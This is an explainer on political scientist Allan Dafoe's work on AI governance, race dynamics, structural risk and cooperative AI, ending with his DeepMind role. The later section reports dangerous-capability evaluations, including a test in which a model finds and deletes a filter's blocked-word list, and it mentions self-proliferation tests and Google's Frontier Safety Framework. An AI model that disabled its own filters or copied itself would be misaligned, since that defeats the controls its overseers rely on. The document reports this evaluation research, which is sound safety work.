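# Allan Dafoe and the link between AI governance and cooperative AI

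## 2016 to 2020: why Dafoe put cooperation at the centre of AI governance

Allan Dafoe is a political scientist who works on the governance of artificial intelligence (AI). He was the founding director of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research group that began at Yale University and moved to Oxford. In 2020 he led the paper that set out "cooperative AI" as a field of research. AI governance means the norms, policies and institutions that shape how people build and use AI, and the study of them. AI safety, a related field, studies the technical question of how to build systems that behave as intended.

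Dafoe holds that much of the danger from advanced AI comes from cooperation problems, in which the parties could all benefit from acting together but cannot easily arrange it. For example, two companies may both want another year of testing before they release a powerful system, but both skip it because neither trusts the other to wait.

### From the causes of war to AI

Before 2016 Dafoe taught at Yale and studied peace between great powers. The Oxford Martin School's short biography, *Allan Dafoe*, mentions work on the liberal peace (the tendency of liberal states not to fight one another) and on reputation and honour as motives for war. Dafoe's interest in AI was older. In *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world* (2018), a podcast interview published by Wiblin and Harris, Dafoe described writing a master's thesis on technological determinism, the view that technology drives social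 change. One of its cases was nineteenth-century Japan, whose rulers tried to keep the outside world away until American warships arrived. Dafoe concluded that military and economic competition limit how far any society can choose its own way of life, an idea Dafoe often returns to in later writing on AI.

AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, turned the interest into a job when it beat a leading human player at the board game Go in 2016. Dafoe used to tell friends that there was still time, because machines were still worse than people at Go. Dafoe had also planned to wait for tenure before working on AI, but now contacted the philosopher Nick Bostrom at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute instead. GovAI dates its founding, at Yale, to the same year. Dafoe moved to Oxford in stages. Good Ventures' *Yale University — Research on the Global Politics of AI* (2017) lists two gifts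 to Yale, together worth $299,320, for research that Dafoe would do partly at the Oxford institute over the following year. Dafoe built up a programme on AI governance at the institute, and it became an academic centre of the university in 2018.

Dafoe also used the war research to set priorities. In a 2017 talk in Boston, Dafoe ranked wars by death toll. Most wars are small, but the two world wars account for most of the deaths, and if one extends the curve, most of the expected harm lies in wars larger than any so far. A scholar who wants to reduce the harm of war should therefore study the rare, enormous ones. Dafoe applied the same reasoning to AI, though in both cases nobody has data on catastrophes that have not happened. When someone at a presentation of the work at Yale asked how it could be empirical, Dafoe admitted that data on the future are hard to get.

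### The 2018 agenda and the race argument

Dafoe's *AI Governance: A Research Agenda* (2018) presents questions and conjectures more than findings. It divides the field into three clusters, which Dafoe explains by comparison with building a city. Research on the technical landscape covers what is possible and at what cost, much as a city's builders need to know the price and strength of steel. Research on AI politics corresponds to studying the city's developers, residents and businesses, who want different things and can end up harming one another. Research on ideal governance corresponds to drawing up the master plan, which describes what everyone would build if they could cooperate.

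Dafoe names four routes to catastrophe: a totalitarianism that surveillance and autonomous weapons make very hard to overthrow, war between great powers, superhuman AI whose goals conflict with human values, and a slow erosion of values under competition. Only the third is a technical failure, and Dafoe thinks it is much more likely if developers are racing. He sees all four as externalities, harms that fall on people other than those who cause them, and infers that good institutions are plausibly close to both necessary and sufficient for dealing with them. That is a very strong claim, and whether institutions are close to sufficient depends on how hard the technical problem turns out to be.

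In Dafoe's race argument, the large gains from being ahead give a developer reason to sacrifice other things, including safety, transparency and accountability, for a better chance at the lead. Dafoe adds that alignment, the task of getting an AI system to do what the people it acts for intend, may require little more than great caution before release. If so, a race reduces the very caution that alignment depends on. This can happen even if no developer is reckless. A company that pauses alone loses its lead, and the world gains little because a rival still releases a system built with less care.

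How dangerous a race becomes depends on how much performance a developer must sacrifice for safety and on how much a small lead is worth. Dafoe lists the views then current on the first question without choosing among them. Some people thought preventing catastrophe would cost 1 to 10 percent of the system's development cost, others 10 to 100 percent, and others more than 100 percent. If the cost is low and small leads matter little, ordinary institutions can probably cope. Dafoe also leaves open whether close races are the most dangerous, as is commonly believed, and cites an economic model by Johannes Hörner in which competition is fiercest when the racers are far apart.

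Beliefs alone can start a race. In his interview with Wiblin and Harris, Dafoe gave the example of Vladimir Putin's remark that whoever leads in AI will rule the world. Putin said this off the cuff at a televised event where Russian students showed their science projects, and news media around the world reported it. A government that sees no military value in AI must still plan for rivals that do, or that think their competitors do. Talk of an arms race can therefore help cause one, and Dafoe urged people to be careful with the phrase.

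### When rivals can agree

For escaping a race, Dafoe offers six conjectures about when international agreement is more likely, and compares AI with other fields on each.

| Agreement is more likely when... | Dafoe's judgement of AI in 2018 |
|---|---|
| 1. the parties see a strong shared interest in a deal | Possibly better than elsewhere, if they come to see unrestricted racing as a threat to human survival |
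| 2. they otherwise trust each other | Possibly better, since China and the West got on fairly well compared with the parties to other arms races |
| 3. they agree on what compliance would consist of | Worse |
| 4. they can verify compliance easily, publicly and fast | Worse, though technical research might help |
| 5. cheating by one side would not quickly endanger the other | Worse, though technical research might help |
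| 6. the incentives to cheat are otherwise low | Worse |

AI does badly on four of the six conditions, and its better results on the other two are fragile. The first holds only if governments come to believe in the danger. The second rests on the diplomacy of 2018, and even then it fitted awkwardly with another passage of the agenda, where Dafoe mentions the American trade war with China and Western fears that China was extracting technology by unfair means. Trust was also important to the argument. Dafoe's slides *AI Strategy, Policy, and Governance* include "Cooperation hinges on trust" among the lessons from a historical study with Waqar Zaidi of attempts at international control of powerful technologies.

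The comparison with nuclear technology shows why conditions 3 to 6 are hard to meet. In 1946, American planners identified steps in producing nuclear material that a country had little reason to take unless it wanted a bomb, and they proposed putting those steps under international control. Dafoe could identify no such steps for AI, since a system built for a harmless task can often do a dangerous one. The expected profits from AI are also far larger than those from nuclear energy were, so the temptation to cheat is greater.

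Dafoe still thought some agreement was possible. The agenda sketches four kinds of international body, in order of increasing power: one that sets safety standards, one that also checks compliance and authorises sanctions, one that can enforce the rules itself, and one that takes over development of the dangerous technology. Dafoe calls the first feasible and almost certainly worth pursuing. The Future of Life Institute's *Governance of AI Programme* (2023), the abstract of an earlier grant to Dafoe, also includes a research workstream on whether outsiders could verify agreements on the use and development of AI.

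### Accidents, misuse and structure

The agenda had already separated accidents from what Dafoe then called systemic risks, which emerge from many agents competing and cooperating. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) developed the idea in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, an article for the national-security site Lawfare, where they called these structural risks, the name that stuck. A structural risk is a risk of harm from the incentives and competition surrounding a technology, without an accident or a malicious user. Zwetsloot and Dafoe criticise analysts for looking only at the last step before the harm, when a person misused a system or the system malfunctioned, and so missing earlier points at which policy could help.

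AI and its surroundings influence each other. The article's main example of AI changing its surroundings is nuclear deterrence, which works because each side knows that the other could absorb a first strike and still hit back. If better sensors and data analysis let one state track its rival's missile submarines, the rival would fear losing its means of retaliation. In a crisis, it would then have a reason to escalate first, even if it wanted only to defend itself. War could follow even if every sensor worked as designed and no AI system took part in the fighting.

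Zwetsloot and Dafoe illustrate the opposite direction with the Uber self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in early 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators then established that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, but that engineers had switched the emergency brake off. The engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than its competitors, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit. Better engineers might have helped, but they would have faced the same market and career pressures. Regulators and courts can change such pressures within a country, but no authority can do so between countries.

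It is debatable whether the Uber crash counts as structural risk, since it was an accident and people at Uber made the decision. In the discussion under *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, the AI researcher Rohin Shah calls the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents for which people rightly or wrongly blame Boeing, and keeps "structural" for cases where no particular person or organisation was in the wrong. By that standard only the nuclear case qualifies. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a later explainer, warns that a category defined by how important the structural causes are will have vague boundaries. The term therefore works better as a reminder to look at incentives than as a way to classify disasters.

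### Why safe systems would not be enough

In his September 2020 essay *AI Governance: Opportunity and Theory of Impact*, Dafoe distinguishes three perspectives on advanced AI. In the superintelligence perspective, one or a few agents are far more capable than any human. In the ecology perspective, a great variety of systems, some of them more like services or corporations than agents, together outperform people at important tasks. In the third perspective, AI is a general-purpose technology, like steam power or electricity, that can transform economies and armies even in fairly mundane forms. Dafoe finds value in all three but thinks that people worried about human extinction rely too heavily on the first.

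In the second and third pictures, much of the risk remains even if the AI system is safe. Dafoe compares AI to the combustion engine, which contributed to urban sprawl, blitzkrieg, strategic bombing and climate change. The engine had these effects while working properly, and it is hard to name any one person or group whose better behaviour would have prevented them. AI could shift power between states in the same way. A state that expects to grow stronger cannot credibly promise not to exploit its strength later, however reliable the technology is, so a declining rival may prefer to fight now.

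Dafoe then generalises the race argument: strong competition will push people to give up anything they value that they can trade for competitive performance. Dafoe calls this value erosion and suggests that global economic competition may already be eroding privacy and relative equality. One reader objected that competition often improves safety, because customers will pay for safer cars and baby products, and that the real problem with AI is harm to third parties. Dafoe's reply made the argument sounder but narrower than the essay's wording suggests, by limiting it to the part of safety that does not help anyone win. The pressure to sacrifice that part is greatest where a little more effort most changes the odds of winning, and it fades for competitors who are hopelessly behind or comfortably ahead. Dafoe agreed that harm to third parties makes matters much worse, but maintained that people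 will also risk their own safety to stay in a contest.

Dafoe argues that research can help with these problems indirectly. At some point chief executives, generals, diplomats or heads of state will make decisions that matter, and research done beforehand can supply them with assets: technical solutions, trusted advisers, a shared perception of the risks, even "a more cooperative worldview". He estimates that about 80 percent of the value of AI governance research comes from the expertise, reputation and connections that researchers build while doing it, rather than from their written answers.

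Dafoe's model is again the history of nuclear control. H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs in 1913 and helped the physicist Leo Szilard see early on that the world would need to control them. Yet the negotiations of 1945 and 1946 depended on espionage, quarrels over Eastern Europe and the personalities of a few officials, which no plan drawn up decades earlier could have covered. Dafoe expects any detailed blueprint for the international control of AI to fail for the same reason, and wants competent people in position when the time comes. The 80 percent is a guess, and it came from the head of a centre that helped train such people. By the end of 2020 GovAI had nine core researchers and 21 affiliates and collaborators. Dafoe had also continued his older line of work and had a forthcoming paper on what makes assurances credible when one state tries to coerce another.

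### Is misalignment the more basic danger?

An obvious objection is that researchers should solve alignment first and that these political questions are secondary. On this view, if a superhuman system pursues the wrong goals, no treaty will restrain it, and the winner of the race will lose along with everyone else.

Shah compared the two problems in a newsletter within weeks of the essay's publication and reached a more moderate conclusion. Shah put the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI at 10 percent if people concerned with the long-term future did nothing extra about it, and was inclined to give about the same weight to structural risks together with other dangers from the interaction of many AI systems. Shah also guessed that alignment received ten to a hundred times as much effort as these risks within effective altruism, the philanthropic movement that Dafoe's agenda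 partly addressed. But Shah considered alignment more tractable. It is a single, comparatively well-defined technical problem, so an hour of work should achieve more there, whereas structural risks require many kinds of expertise and have historically been reduced more by regulation than by technical research. Shah was unsure which of the two a computer scientist should choose, and recommended governance to generalists.

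Dafoe offers several replies. In the 2017 talk, Dafoe conjectured that alignment is manageable if developers have enough time to test the finished system, and almost impossible if they do not. Whether the technical problem gets solved would then depend on the race. Dafoe called this plausible but gave no evidence, and explained when questioned that it covers only the case of a single person who knows what they want from the machine. The agenda adds that the governance problem gets harder the more developers have to give up for safety, because they then have more to gain by skipping it. Pessimism about alignment is therefore also a reason to worry about competition. In the essay, Dafoe argues that governance work and safety research can substitute for each other, since a less intense race reduces the burden on safety research and better safety techniques make a race less deadly.

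These replies show that competition matters even to someone who fears misaligned AI above all else, but not that it matters more than misalignment. If nobody knows how to align a superhuman system, extra time helps only if someone uses it to find out how, and Shah's point about where an hour of work does the most good still stands.

In all these writings, the parties who must cooperate are states, companies and the people who work for them, and AI is mostly what they compete over. Dafoe sometimes treats AI as an aid to cooperation, as when he asks in the agenda whether it could provide mediators between governments or surveillance that would let rivals check on one another. The ecology perspective describes a world of many AI systems, but Dafoe uses it to widen the range of social risks and does not ask how one system should bargain with another or keep a promise to it. "Open Problems in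 Cooperative AI", which Dafoe wrote mostly with DeepMind researchers, addresses that question.

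## 2019 to 2021: the research agenda for cooperative AI

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes et al., 2020) proposed a field of AI research devoted to cooperation. The first draft dates from August 2019, more than a year before Dafoe's essay on the three perspectives, and the final version appeared on 15 December 2020. Dafoe was at GovAI and all seven co-authors were at DeepMind, so he collaborated with DeepMind researchers before he worked there.

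They prepared the paper for a workshop on 12 December at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. *Workshop: Cooperative AI* (Graepel, Amodei and colleagues, 2020) invited papers on subjects such as bargaining agents, commitment problems and trust. The nine organisers included Dafoe, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Dario Amodei, who is now chief executive of Anthropic.

One of the speakers was the political scientist James Fearon, whose work on the causes of war underlies much of the paper. In his theory, rational parties fail to cooperate either because they lack information about each other or because they cannot make believable promises and threats. Scholars of war use the theory to explain why states fight even though a settlement would spare both sides the losses of war, and Dafoe and the DeepMind researchers also applied it to machines.

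### Vertical and horizontal coordination

Dafoe and colleagues define cooperative AI as AI research that tries to help individuals, both humans and machines, find ways to improve their joint welfare. It covers agents that can bargain, tools such as machine translation that help people cooperate, and research on cooperation itself. They wanted a precise definition because they feared that the term would otherwise become hard to distinguish from "beneficial" or "trustworthy" AI.

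They also distinguish the field from alignment, which is a problem of vertical coordination, between a machine agent and the person or body it acts for. Cooperative AI is mainly about horizontal coordination, between parties with their own interests or the agents acting for them. Suppose the buyer and the seller of a house each send an AI agent to negotiate. Vertical coordination succeeds if each agent pursues what its client wants. The sale can still fall through if each agent bluffs about its client's limit, as a loyal human agent might, and better alignment would not prevent that. The race argument is similar, since a system that obeys its developer perfectly gives rival developers no reason to trust each other.

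Horizontal problems can arise even when all the agents serve nearly the same goal. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) describes two AI agents that jointly provide a service. Each agent picks a quality level from 0 to 7, and the lower level determines the quality of the whole service. Each agent's payoff is that overall quality, plus a bonus of 4 if its own level is the lower one, or 2 if they tie. If both pick 7, each gets 9. But an agent that drops to 6 gets 10, the other then does better by dropping to 5, and this continues down to 0. The only equilibrium, meaning a pair of choices from which neither agent gains by changing alone, is 0 and 0. Each agent then gets 2 and the public gets a worthless service. Adding more quality levels can make the bonus arbitrarily small relative to the maximum quality without changing the outcome. This strengthens the case for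 studying cooperation, but it also makes the division of labour less clear than the paper suggests, because someone who aligns many agents with a single public still has a horizontal problem to solve.

### Four capabilities and four games

Dafoe and colleagues group the skills that cooperation requires under understanding, communication, commitment and institutions. They illustrate each with a simple game in which two players, Row and Column, choose at the same time between a cooperative option and another one. The table lists Row's payoff first.

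| Game | Both cooperate | Only Row cooperates | Only Column cooperates | Neither cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided assurance game | 1, 1 | −0.1, 0 | 0, 0.5 | 1, 0 |
| Stag Hunt | 1, 1 | −1.2, 0 | 0, −1.2 | 0, 0 |
| Chicken | 1, 1 | 0.5, 1.5 | 1.5, 0.5 | 0, 0 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 1, 1 | −0.5, 1.5 | 1.5, −0.5 | 0, 0 |

**Understanding.** In the one-sided assurance game, two researchers each choose a problem to work on. Column always prefers problem C, while Row mainly wants to work on whatever Column chooses. If Row knows Column's preference, both choose C and each gets a payoff of 1. If Row thinks the chance that Column will choose C is below about 52 percent, Row chooses D and gets 0, while Column works on C alone and gets 0.5.

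Observing how a player behaves does not always reveal why. In an example from Jesse Clifton of the Center for Long-Term Risk, which Shah summarised in the Alignment Newsletter, a player always refuses offers of less than $4 out of $10. The player may be building a reputation for toughness, or may have committed in advance to refusing. Both explanations fit any amount of data, but only a player building a reputation would accept $1 in a one-off game. Better understanding can also undermine cooperation. In a Prisoner's Dilemma of known length, players who reason all the way back from the last round will defect at once, while players who reason less far can keep cooperating.

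**Communication.** Stag Hunt has two equilibria, so players can't tell what to do from the payoffs alone. Each player gets 1 if both hunt stag, loses 1.2 by hunting stag alone, and gets 0 by hunting hare either way. If the partner hunts stag with probability *p*, hunting stag has an expected payoff of *p* − 1.2(1 − *p*), which is above zero only if *p* exceeds 1.2/2.2, or about 55 percent. If each player thinks the other is less likely than that to hunt stag, both will hunt hare, even though both would gain from hunting stag together. If one of them announces "stag" and the other believes it, both do best to hunt stag.

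The payoffs determine how much talking helps. In this version of the Stag Hunt, someone who plans to hunt hare gains nothing by lying. In the version Clifton uses in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a hare hunter gets 2 if the partner hunts stag and 1 otherwise, so even a player who plans to hunt hare benefits from convincing the partner that they will hunt stag. Dafoe and colleagues accept that conflicting interests undermine communication in general, and look to AI for remedies such as trusted mediators and cryptography. Hospitals, for example, could let researchers analyse patients' records without handing the records over.

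**Commitment.** In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. Talking does little, since either can pretend not to hear. If one driver credibly commits to going straight, say by removing the steering wheel, the other gets 0.5 for swerving and 0 for crashing, and so does better to swerve. This avoids the crash, but the total payoff is 2, the same as if both had swerved, and the driver who committed gets three quarters of it. If both commit at the same moment, they crash.

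In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who commits to cooperating unconditionally invites exploitation, but one who can commit to cooperating if and only if the other does removes the dilemma. Such conditional commitments are usually hard to make alone. Dafoe and colleagues discuss reputation, delegation to a trusted third party, contracts and hardware as commitment devices, which make a promise or threat credible. For instance, tamper-proof recordings from a self-driving car's sensors could show who caused an accident.

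**Institutions.** Norms, laws and organisations can change the game, for example by linking today's Prisoner's Dilemma to later ones. Suppose both players cooperate until someone defects, and then defect forever. A player who keeps cooperating gets 1 every round, and one who defects gets 1.5 now and 0 afterwards. Let δ, the discount factor, be the weight a player gives to a payoff one round later. Cooperation is then worth 1 + δ + δ² + … = 1/(1 − δ), which is at least 1.5 when δ is at least 1/3. So with these payoffs even fairly impatient players can sustain cooperation.

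Dafoe and colleagues name tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move, as another strategy that works. They mistakenly call it subgame-perfect, meaning that players would want to carry out its threats if someone defected. Conitzer and Oesterheld point out that permanent retaliation is subgame-perfect but tit-for-tat is not. If one player defects once and the other retaliates, the two then take turns exploiting each other, and the retaliator gets 1.5, −0.5, 1.5 and so on. Forgiving the defection brings 1 in every round, which is worth more whenever δ is above 1/3.

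Repetition also has limits, since some events, such as a nuclear war, happen only once. It can be fragile too. In a model by Moon and Conitzer, players hear about defections through a social network, and gradual changes in conditions could suddenly switch the outcome from everyone cooperating to no one cooperating.

Fearon conjectured that designing institutions is harder and more important than playing well within them. Dafoe and colleagues hope that machine learning can help design auctions, tax policies and voting rules. But they note that people may value a simple voting rule partly because they can see how it works, and might not trust a rule that a neural network designed, even if it gave better results.

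### Had AI research neglected cooperation?

AI's best-known victories in chess, Go, two-player poker and StarCraft came in games where one side's gain is the other's loss, so the players had no reason to cooperate. Dafoe and colleagues wanted more research on games of common interest and especially on mixed-motive games, in which the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. They point out that two players with two options each can play 144 distinct games, depending on how each player ranks the outcomes, and that the overwhelming majority of these games contain some common interest. But this count weights every game equally, so it doesn't show how often each kind occurs in real life.

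They also used keywords such as "chess", "social dilemma" and "coalitional" to sort multi-agent papers into common interest, mixed motives and pure conflict, and then compared how often different fields cited each type. About 10 to 15 percent of the multi-agent citations in machine learning and reinforcement learning papers were to work on pure conflict, compared with 2 percent in economics and 4 percent in other multi-agent research.

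Dafoe and colleagues call the method a rough proxy and publish neither the full list of keywords nor the number of papers. A paper that mentions a chess program as a milestone counts the same as one that builds on the program's methods. Even in machine learning, at least 85 percent of the multi-agent citations went to papers outside the pure-conflict category. The figures are decent evidence that machine-learning researchers paid more attention to pure conflict than economists did, but not that few people were studying cooperation. Researchers also had a good reason to begin with two-player zero-sum games, which are much easier to solve, and some of the methods carry over. An algorithm from poker research later improved results in mixed-motive settings.

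The subject was not new. In the paper, Dafoe and colleagues trace research on interacting agents back to the 1970s, and credit Sarit Kraus, one of the workshop's organisers, with arguing in 1997 for the study of mixed-motive problems. They describe their proposal as a bet that these scattered researchers would make more progress by talking to one another and to social scientists.

### Parallel proposals in 2020

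Other researchers were making similar proposals. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) sort problems by the number of people delegating a task and the number of AI systems they delegate it to. They observe that most research on catastrophic AI risk had dealt with one person and one system. They argue that this situation would not last, because once one person can direct a powerful system, outsiders will want a share of the control, its creators may disagree about how to use it, and other laboratories will copy it.

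It is less clear whether anyone needs to prepare technical solutions in advance. Critch and Krueger support the optimistic view with the Montreal Protocol, which countries signed 14 years after scientists discovered that certain chemicals damage the ozone layer. They support the pessimistic view with the stock-market "flash crash" of May 2010, to which competing trading algorithms contributed. They do not predict which view is right, and recommend preparing either way. Their concern is human extinction, whereas Dafoe and colleagues justify the field by its benefits at every scale and take their main examples from road traffic and pandemics.

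*Artificial Intelligence & Cooperation* (Bertino, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2020) was written for the Computing Community Consortium, an American body that advises on research priorities, and called for a federal programme. It deals mostly with people working alongside machines. One of its examples, which is largely a vertical problem, is an assistant that learns what its user wants by watching. It sees the user eat a candy bar and offers another, although the user would rather go to the gym.

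Dafoe and colleagues cite both documents. They also thank Andrew Critch for comments, so the two efforts were not fully independent. The idea was clearly circulating by 2020. The paper's most distinctive feature is its use of bargaining theory from political science to organise a programme for a deep-learning laboratory.

### When better cooperation does harm

Cooperative competence is the ability of an agent or group to reach and keep mutually beneficial arrangements. Dafoe and colleagues concede that it can hurt people outside the arrangement. For example, online reputation systems can help criminals find reliable partners, which harms their victims. Firms can collude to raise prices, and pricing algorithms may learn to do this without explicit communication. Conitzer and Oesterheld add that some approaches to AI safety rely on AI systems competing with one another, so their designers would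 not want the systems to cooperate.

Cooperative skills can also be used to coerce others. An agent that understands others well can find their weaknesses, and one that can make credible promises can usually make credible threats. The coercive side would be hard to remove altogether, because cooperation often depends on punishment. A contract, for example, works because whoever breaks it faces a penalty.

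Despite this, Dafoe and colleagues hypothesize that large and widely shared gains in cooperative competence tend to do good overall. They give three arguments, and each has a serious weakness.

Dafoe and colleagues begin with the definition of cooperation, which guarantees that the people who cooperate gain. They treat harm to outsiders as a side effect and argue that if everyone gets better at cooperating, the direct gains will plausibly outweigh it. But a skill can be widespread even if each group that uses it includes few people. If firms in every industry became better at fixing prices, most people would still lose as customers. Dafoe and colleagues accept that their argument depends on the social context and call for research on the question.

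They also expect gains in coercive skill to cancel out, much as two chess players who train equally hard stay evenly matched, while gains in cooperative skill add up. They extend this to destructive weapons and argue that nuclear arms have not led to more destruction, because leaders who have them treat each other more cautiously. Dafoe's earlier work gives reasons to doubt this. In 2017 he argued that most of the expected harm of war comes from rare wars larger than any so far. If so, 75 years without a nuclear war are weak evidence that nuclear arms are not making the world more destructive. Zwetsloot and Dafoe had also described how better sensors could undermine deterrence. Nor do gains in coercive skill cancel out in the game of Chicken, where two drivers who both become better at committing to go straight are more likely to crash.

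Dafoe and colleagues argue from history that larger cooperative structures have tended to do better than small parasitic ones, as single cells gave way to organisms and tribes to states. But they also write that competition between groups plausibly drove these transitions. If so, the history shows that groups which cooperate well internally tend to win contests, but not that the losers, or even most members of the winning groups, were better off.

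A more promising idea in the paper is to look for skills that help cooperation more than coercion. One candidate is cheap talk (messages that bind nobody and don't directly affect payoffs), because a listener who gains nothing from it can ignore it. Another is the ability to make commitments that take effect only if all the parties consent. In Chicken, a contract that both drivers must sign could bind both to swerve, for a payoff of 1 each, whereas a commitment device that one driver can use alone rewards whoever threatens first. People outside the contract would still have no say, so requiring consent reduces coercion more than collusion.

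### The *Nature* comment and Shah's assessment

In May 2021 *Nature* published a four-page comment, "Cooperative AI: machines must learn to find common ground". Dafoe, Yoram Bachrach, Kate Larson and Thore Graepel, who had co-written the longer paper, wrote it with Horvitz and Gillian Hadfield of the University of Toronto. Horvitz and Hadfield had both helped organise the workshop.

The emphasis moved from games between agents towards AI's place among people. According to the University of Waterloo's *Kate Larson and her colleagues publish commentary in Nature* (2021), the comment starts from the point that assistants and recommendation algorithms deal with billions of people every day but have little understanding of them. Larson and her five colleagues also thought that cooperative intelligence was unlikely to emerge as a by-product of other AI research. If general progress in AI does bring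 cooperative skill with it, the case for a separate field is weaker, and the citation counts cannot show whether it does.

Shah reviewed the comment in the Alignment Newsletter. Shah worked at DeepMind but was writing in a personal capacity, and had commented on the 2020 paper and given a short talk at the workshop. Shah saw three ways in which the agenda could reduce existential risk. AI systems that are good at cooperating with any kind of agent should be less likely to fall into traps such as failed bargains or races to commit first. Systems that are good at cooperating with humans should be easier to align. Systems that help others cooperate could reduce dangers such as nuclear war, engineered pandemics and climate change. Shah was most hopeful about this last route because it has the most room for improvement.

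Shah was less sure about the method. The comment favoured multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which agents learn by trial and error alongside each other, as a way to get AI systems to cooperate with one another. Shah found this plausible but not obvious, and suggested that it might be better to train a large language model on text and then fine-tune it to be cooperative using human judgements. Developers have since built most general-purpose assistants in roughly this way. Contrary to what the six authors expected, a model that learns from many examples of people bargaining and making promises may acquire considerable cooperative skill before anyone trains it to cooperate. But if the human judges mainly reward a model for pleasing its own user, the fine-tuning addresses the vertical problem but not the horizontal one.

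## 2021 to 2026: Dafoe's move to DeepMind and work there

In 2021 DeepMind, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, offered Dafoe a senior role. Oxford ruled out a dual appointment, without which GovAI could not remain an Oxford research centre. GovAI announced in *The Centre for the Governance of AI is becoming a nonprofit* that it would leave the university. It had considered leaving before, because a nonprofit would have less administration and most of its members already worked elsewhere.

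The original plan was for Dafoe to stay on as co-leader of GovAI. By the time it relaunched, Ben Garfinkel, a founding member of the Yale group, was running it as acting director. As president, Dafoe advised the organisation and collaborated on research. According to Garfinkel, GovAI raised $3.8 million in 2021 for its work in the following years.

Dafoe explained the move in a podcast interview that 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, published in February 2025. Dafoe had been informally advising DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, and its co-founder Shane Legg, and thought that an insider would understand the company's decisions better and could advise more of the people making them. Dafoe also believes that in a crisis much depends on the ideas and character of the few people making the decisions, and wanted to support leaders who take safety seriously. This reasoning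 applies the 2020 essay's theory of how research has influence to a single company. But Dafoe's race argument implies that rivals put pressure on a company to hurry however wise its leaders are. Dafoe also works for Hassabis and Legg, and so may not be impartial in thinking highly of them.

### The conflict-of-interest dispute

On the Effective Altruism Forum, a user called ofer asked whether GovAI would still study the regulation of AI companies. Such regulation can affect Alphabet's share price, so ofer thought a centre co-led by a DeepMind employee had a severe conflict of interest in anything it did, or avoided doing, on the subject. Ofer also claimed that Alphabet had a legal duty to maximise its share price, but later withdrew that claim while keeping the rest of the argument.

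GovAI replied that it would keep working on regulation, and that its policy research had rarely taken sides on whether there should be more or less of it. It aimed for a board on which no single sector (industry, policy or academia) had a majority. Anyone with a clear conflict of interest would withdraw from the decision, for example if GovAI ever ranked AI companies by how responsible they were. GovAI later said that it was not accepting money from private companies at the time. One commenter welcomed this but wanted a permanent ban, arguing that even the prospect of company funding could influence research.

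Recusal works for decisions that people can anticipate, such as a ranking, but it does little when nobody proposes a report in the first place, which was half of ofer's worry. The gradual loosening of Dafoe's ties to GovAI probably did more to address that problem. Dafoe was still a trustee in July 2024, but by late 2026 GovAI's *Team* page listed Dafoe only as an affiliate and not as one of the four board members.

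### Testing models for dangerous capabilities

Dafoe's first title at DeepMind was head of long-term strategy and governance, according to an undated biography from the University of California's Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation. His website listed him as "Director of Frontier Safety and Governance" in July 2024, and GovAI's 2026 page lists him as "Senior Director of Frontier Strategy & Governance". "Frontier" refers to the most capable general-purpose models, such as Google's Gemini.

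In the interview, Dafoe described a small team that evaluates dangerous capabilities, advises on policy and regulation, and plans for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most tasks. He also helped write "Levels of AGI", an attempt to define the term precisely. He thinks AGI covers a wide range of possible systems with different strengths, which developers may reach by different routes, and that people are wrong to picture it as a single human-like system.

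The team uses evaluations to try to establish the most a model can do in a risky area. In "Evaluating frontier models for dangerous capabilities" (2024), Dafoe and other DeepMind researchers tested Gemini 1.0 on persuasion and deception, cyberattacks, self-proliferation (the skills a model would need to set up copies of itself) and self-reasoning. In one self-reasoning test, the model had to write a text containing certain words, but a filter blanked them out. To succeed, it had to notice the failure, find the filter's word list in a mock file directory and delete the words. Gemini did badly at self-reasoning. On a five-point scale that Dafoe called very subjective, it scored 3 for persuasion, 2 for self-proliferation, and between 1 and 2 for cyberattacks and self-reasoning.

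Those scores are for a model that Google has long since replaced, and Dafoe warned at the time that cyber capabilities could grow significantly within 6 to 18 months. A low score is also weak evidence of low capability unless the testers have given the model good tools and enough room to reason. Google's security researchers found that such support greatly improved models' performance on cyber tasks. None of the four areas covers bargaining or keeping promises. Dafoe said in the interview that researchers still needed an empirical science of how skilled AI systems are at cooperating.

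### The Frontier Safety Framework

The team's work also led to the Frontier Safety Framework, Google's rules for managing severe risks from its most capable models. The first version came out in May 2024. The fourth, version 3.1, came out in April 2026 (Google DeepMind, *Frontier Safety Framework*, 2026). Rijo (2026) reported in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* that it was still the newest version in September.

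Google DeepMind works out how a model could contribute to severe harm through chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, or the acceleration or automation of AI research. For each danger, it defines a "critical capability level", the minimum abilities a model would need to contribute to such harm. A model reaches the level for automating AI research if it could replace any Google team that works on improving AI, at roughly the same cost. An alert threshold below each level gives early warning. When a model crosses the threshold, the company draws up a response, which usually includes protecting the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from theft and making the model harder to misuse. The company can release a model that has reached a critical level once it judges the remaining risk acceptable.

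Google DeepMind acknowledges that some of these precautions will protect society only if all relevant developers provide similar protection. If one company guards its weights well and another with an equally capable model does not, thieves can steal from the second.

Rivals' behaviour also affects which risks Google DeepMind will accept. When deciding whether it has done enough to prevent misuse of a model, the company may consider what other public models can do and how well their developers protect them. It reasons that releasing a model adds little risk if similarly capable models with few safeguards are already available. It can also consider its model weights secure enough if they are as well protected as those of comparable models.

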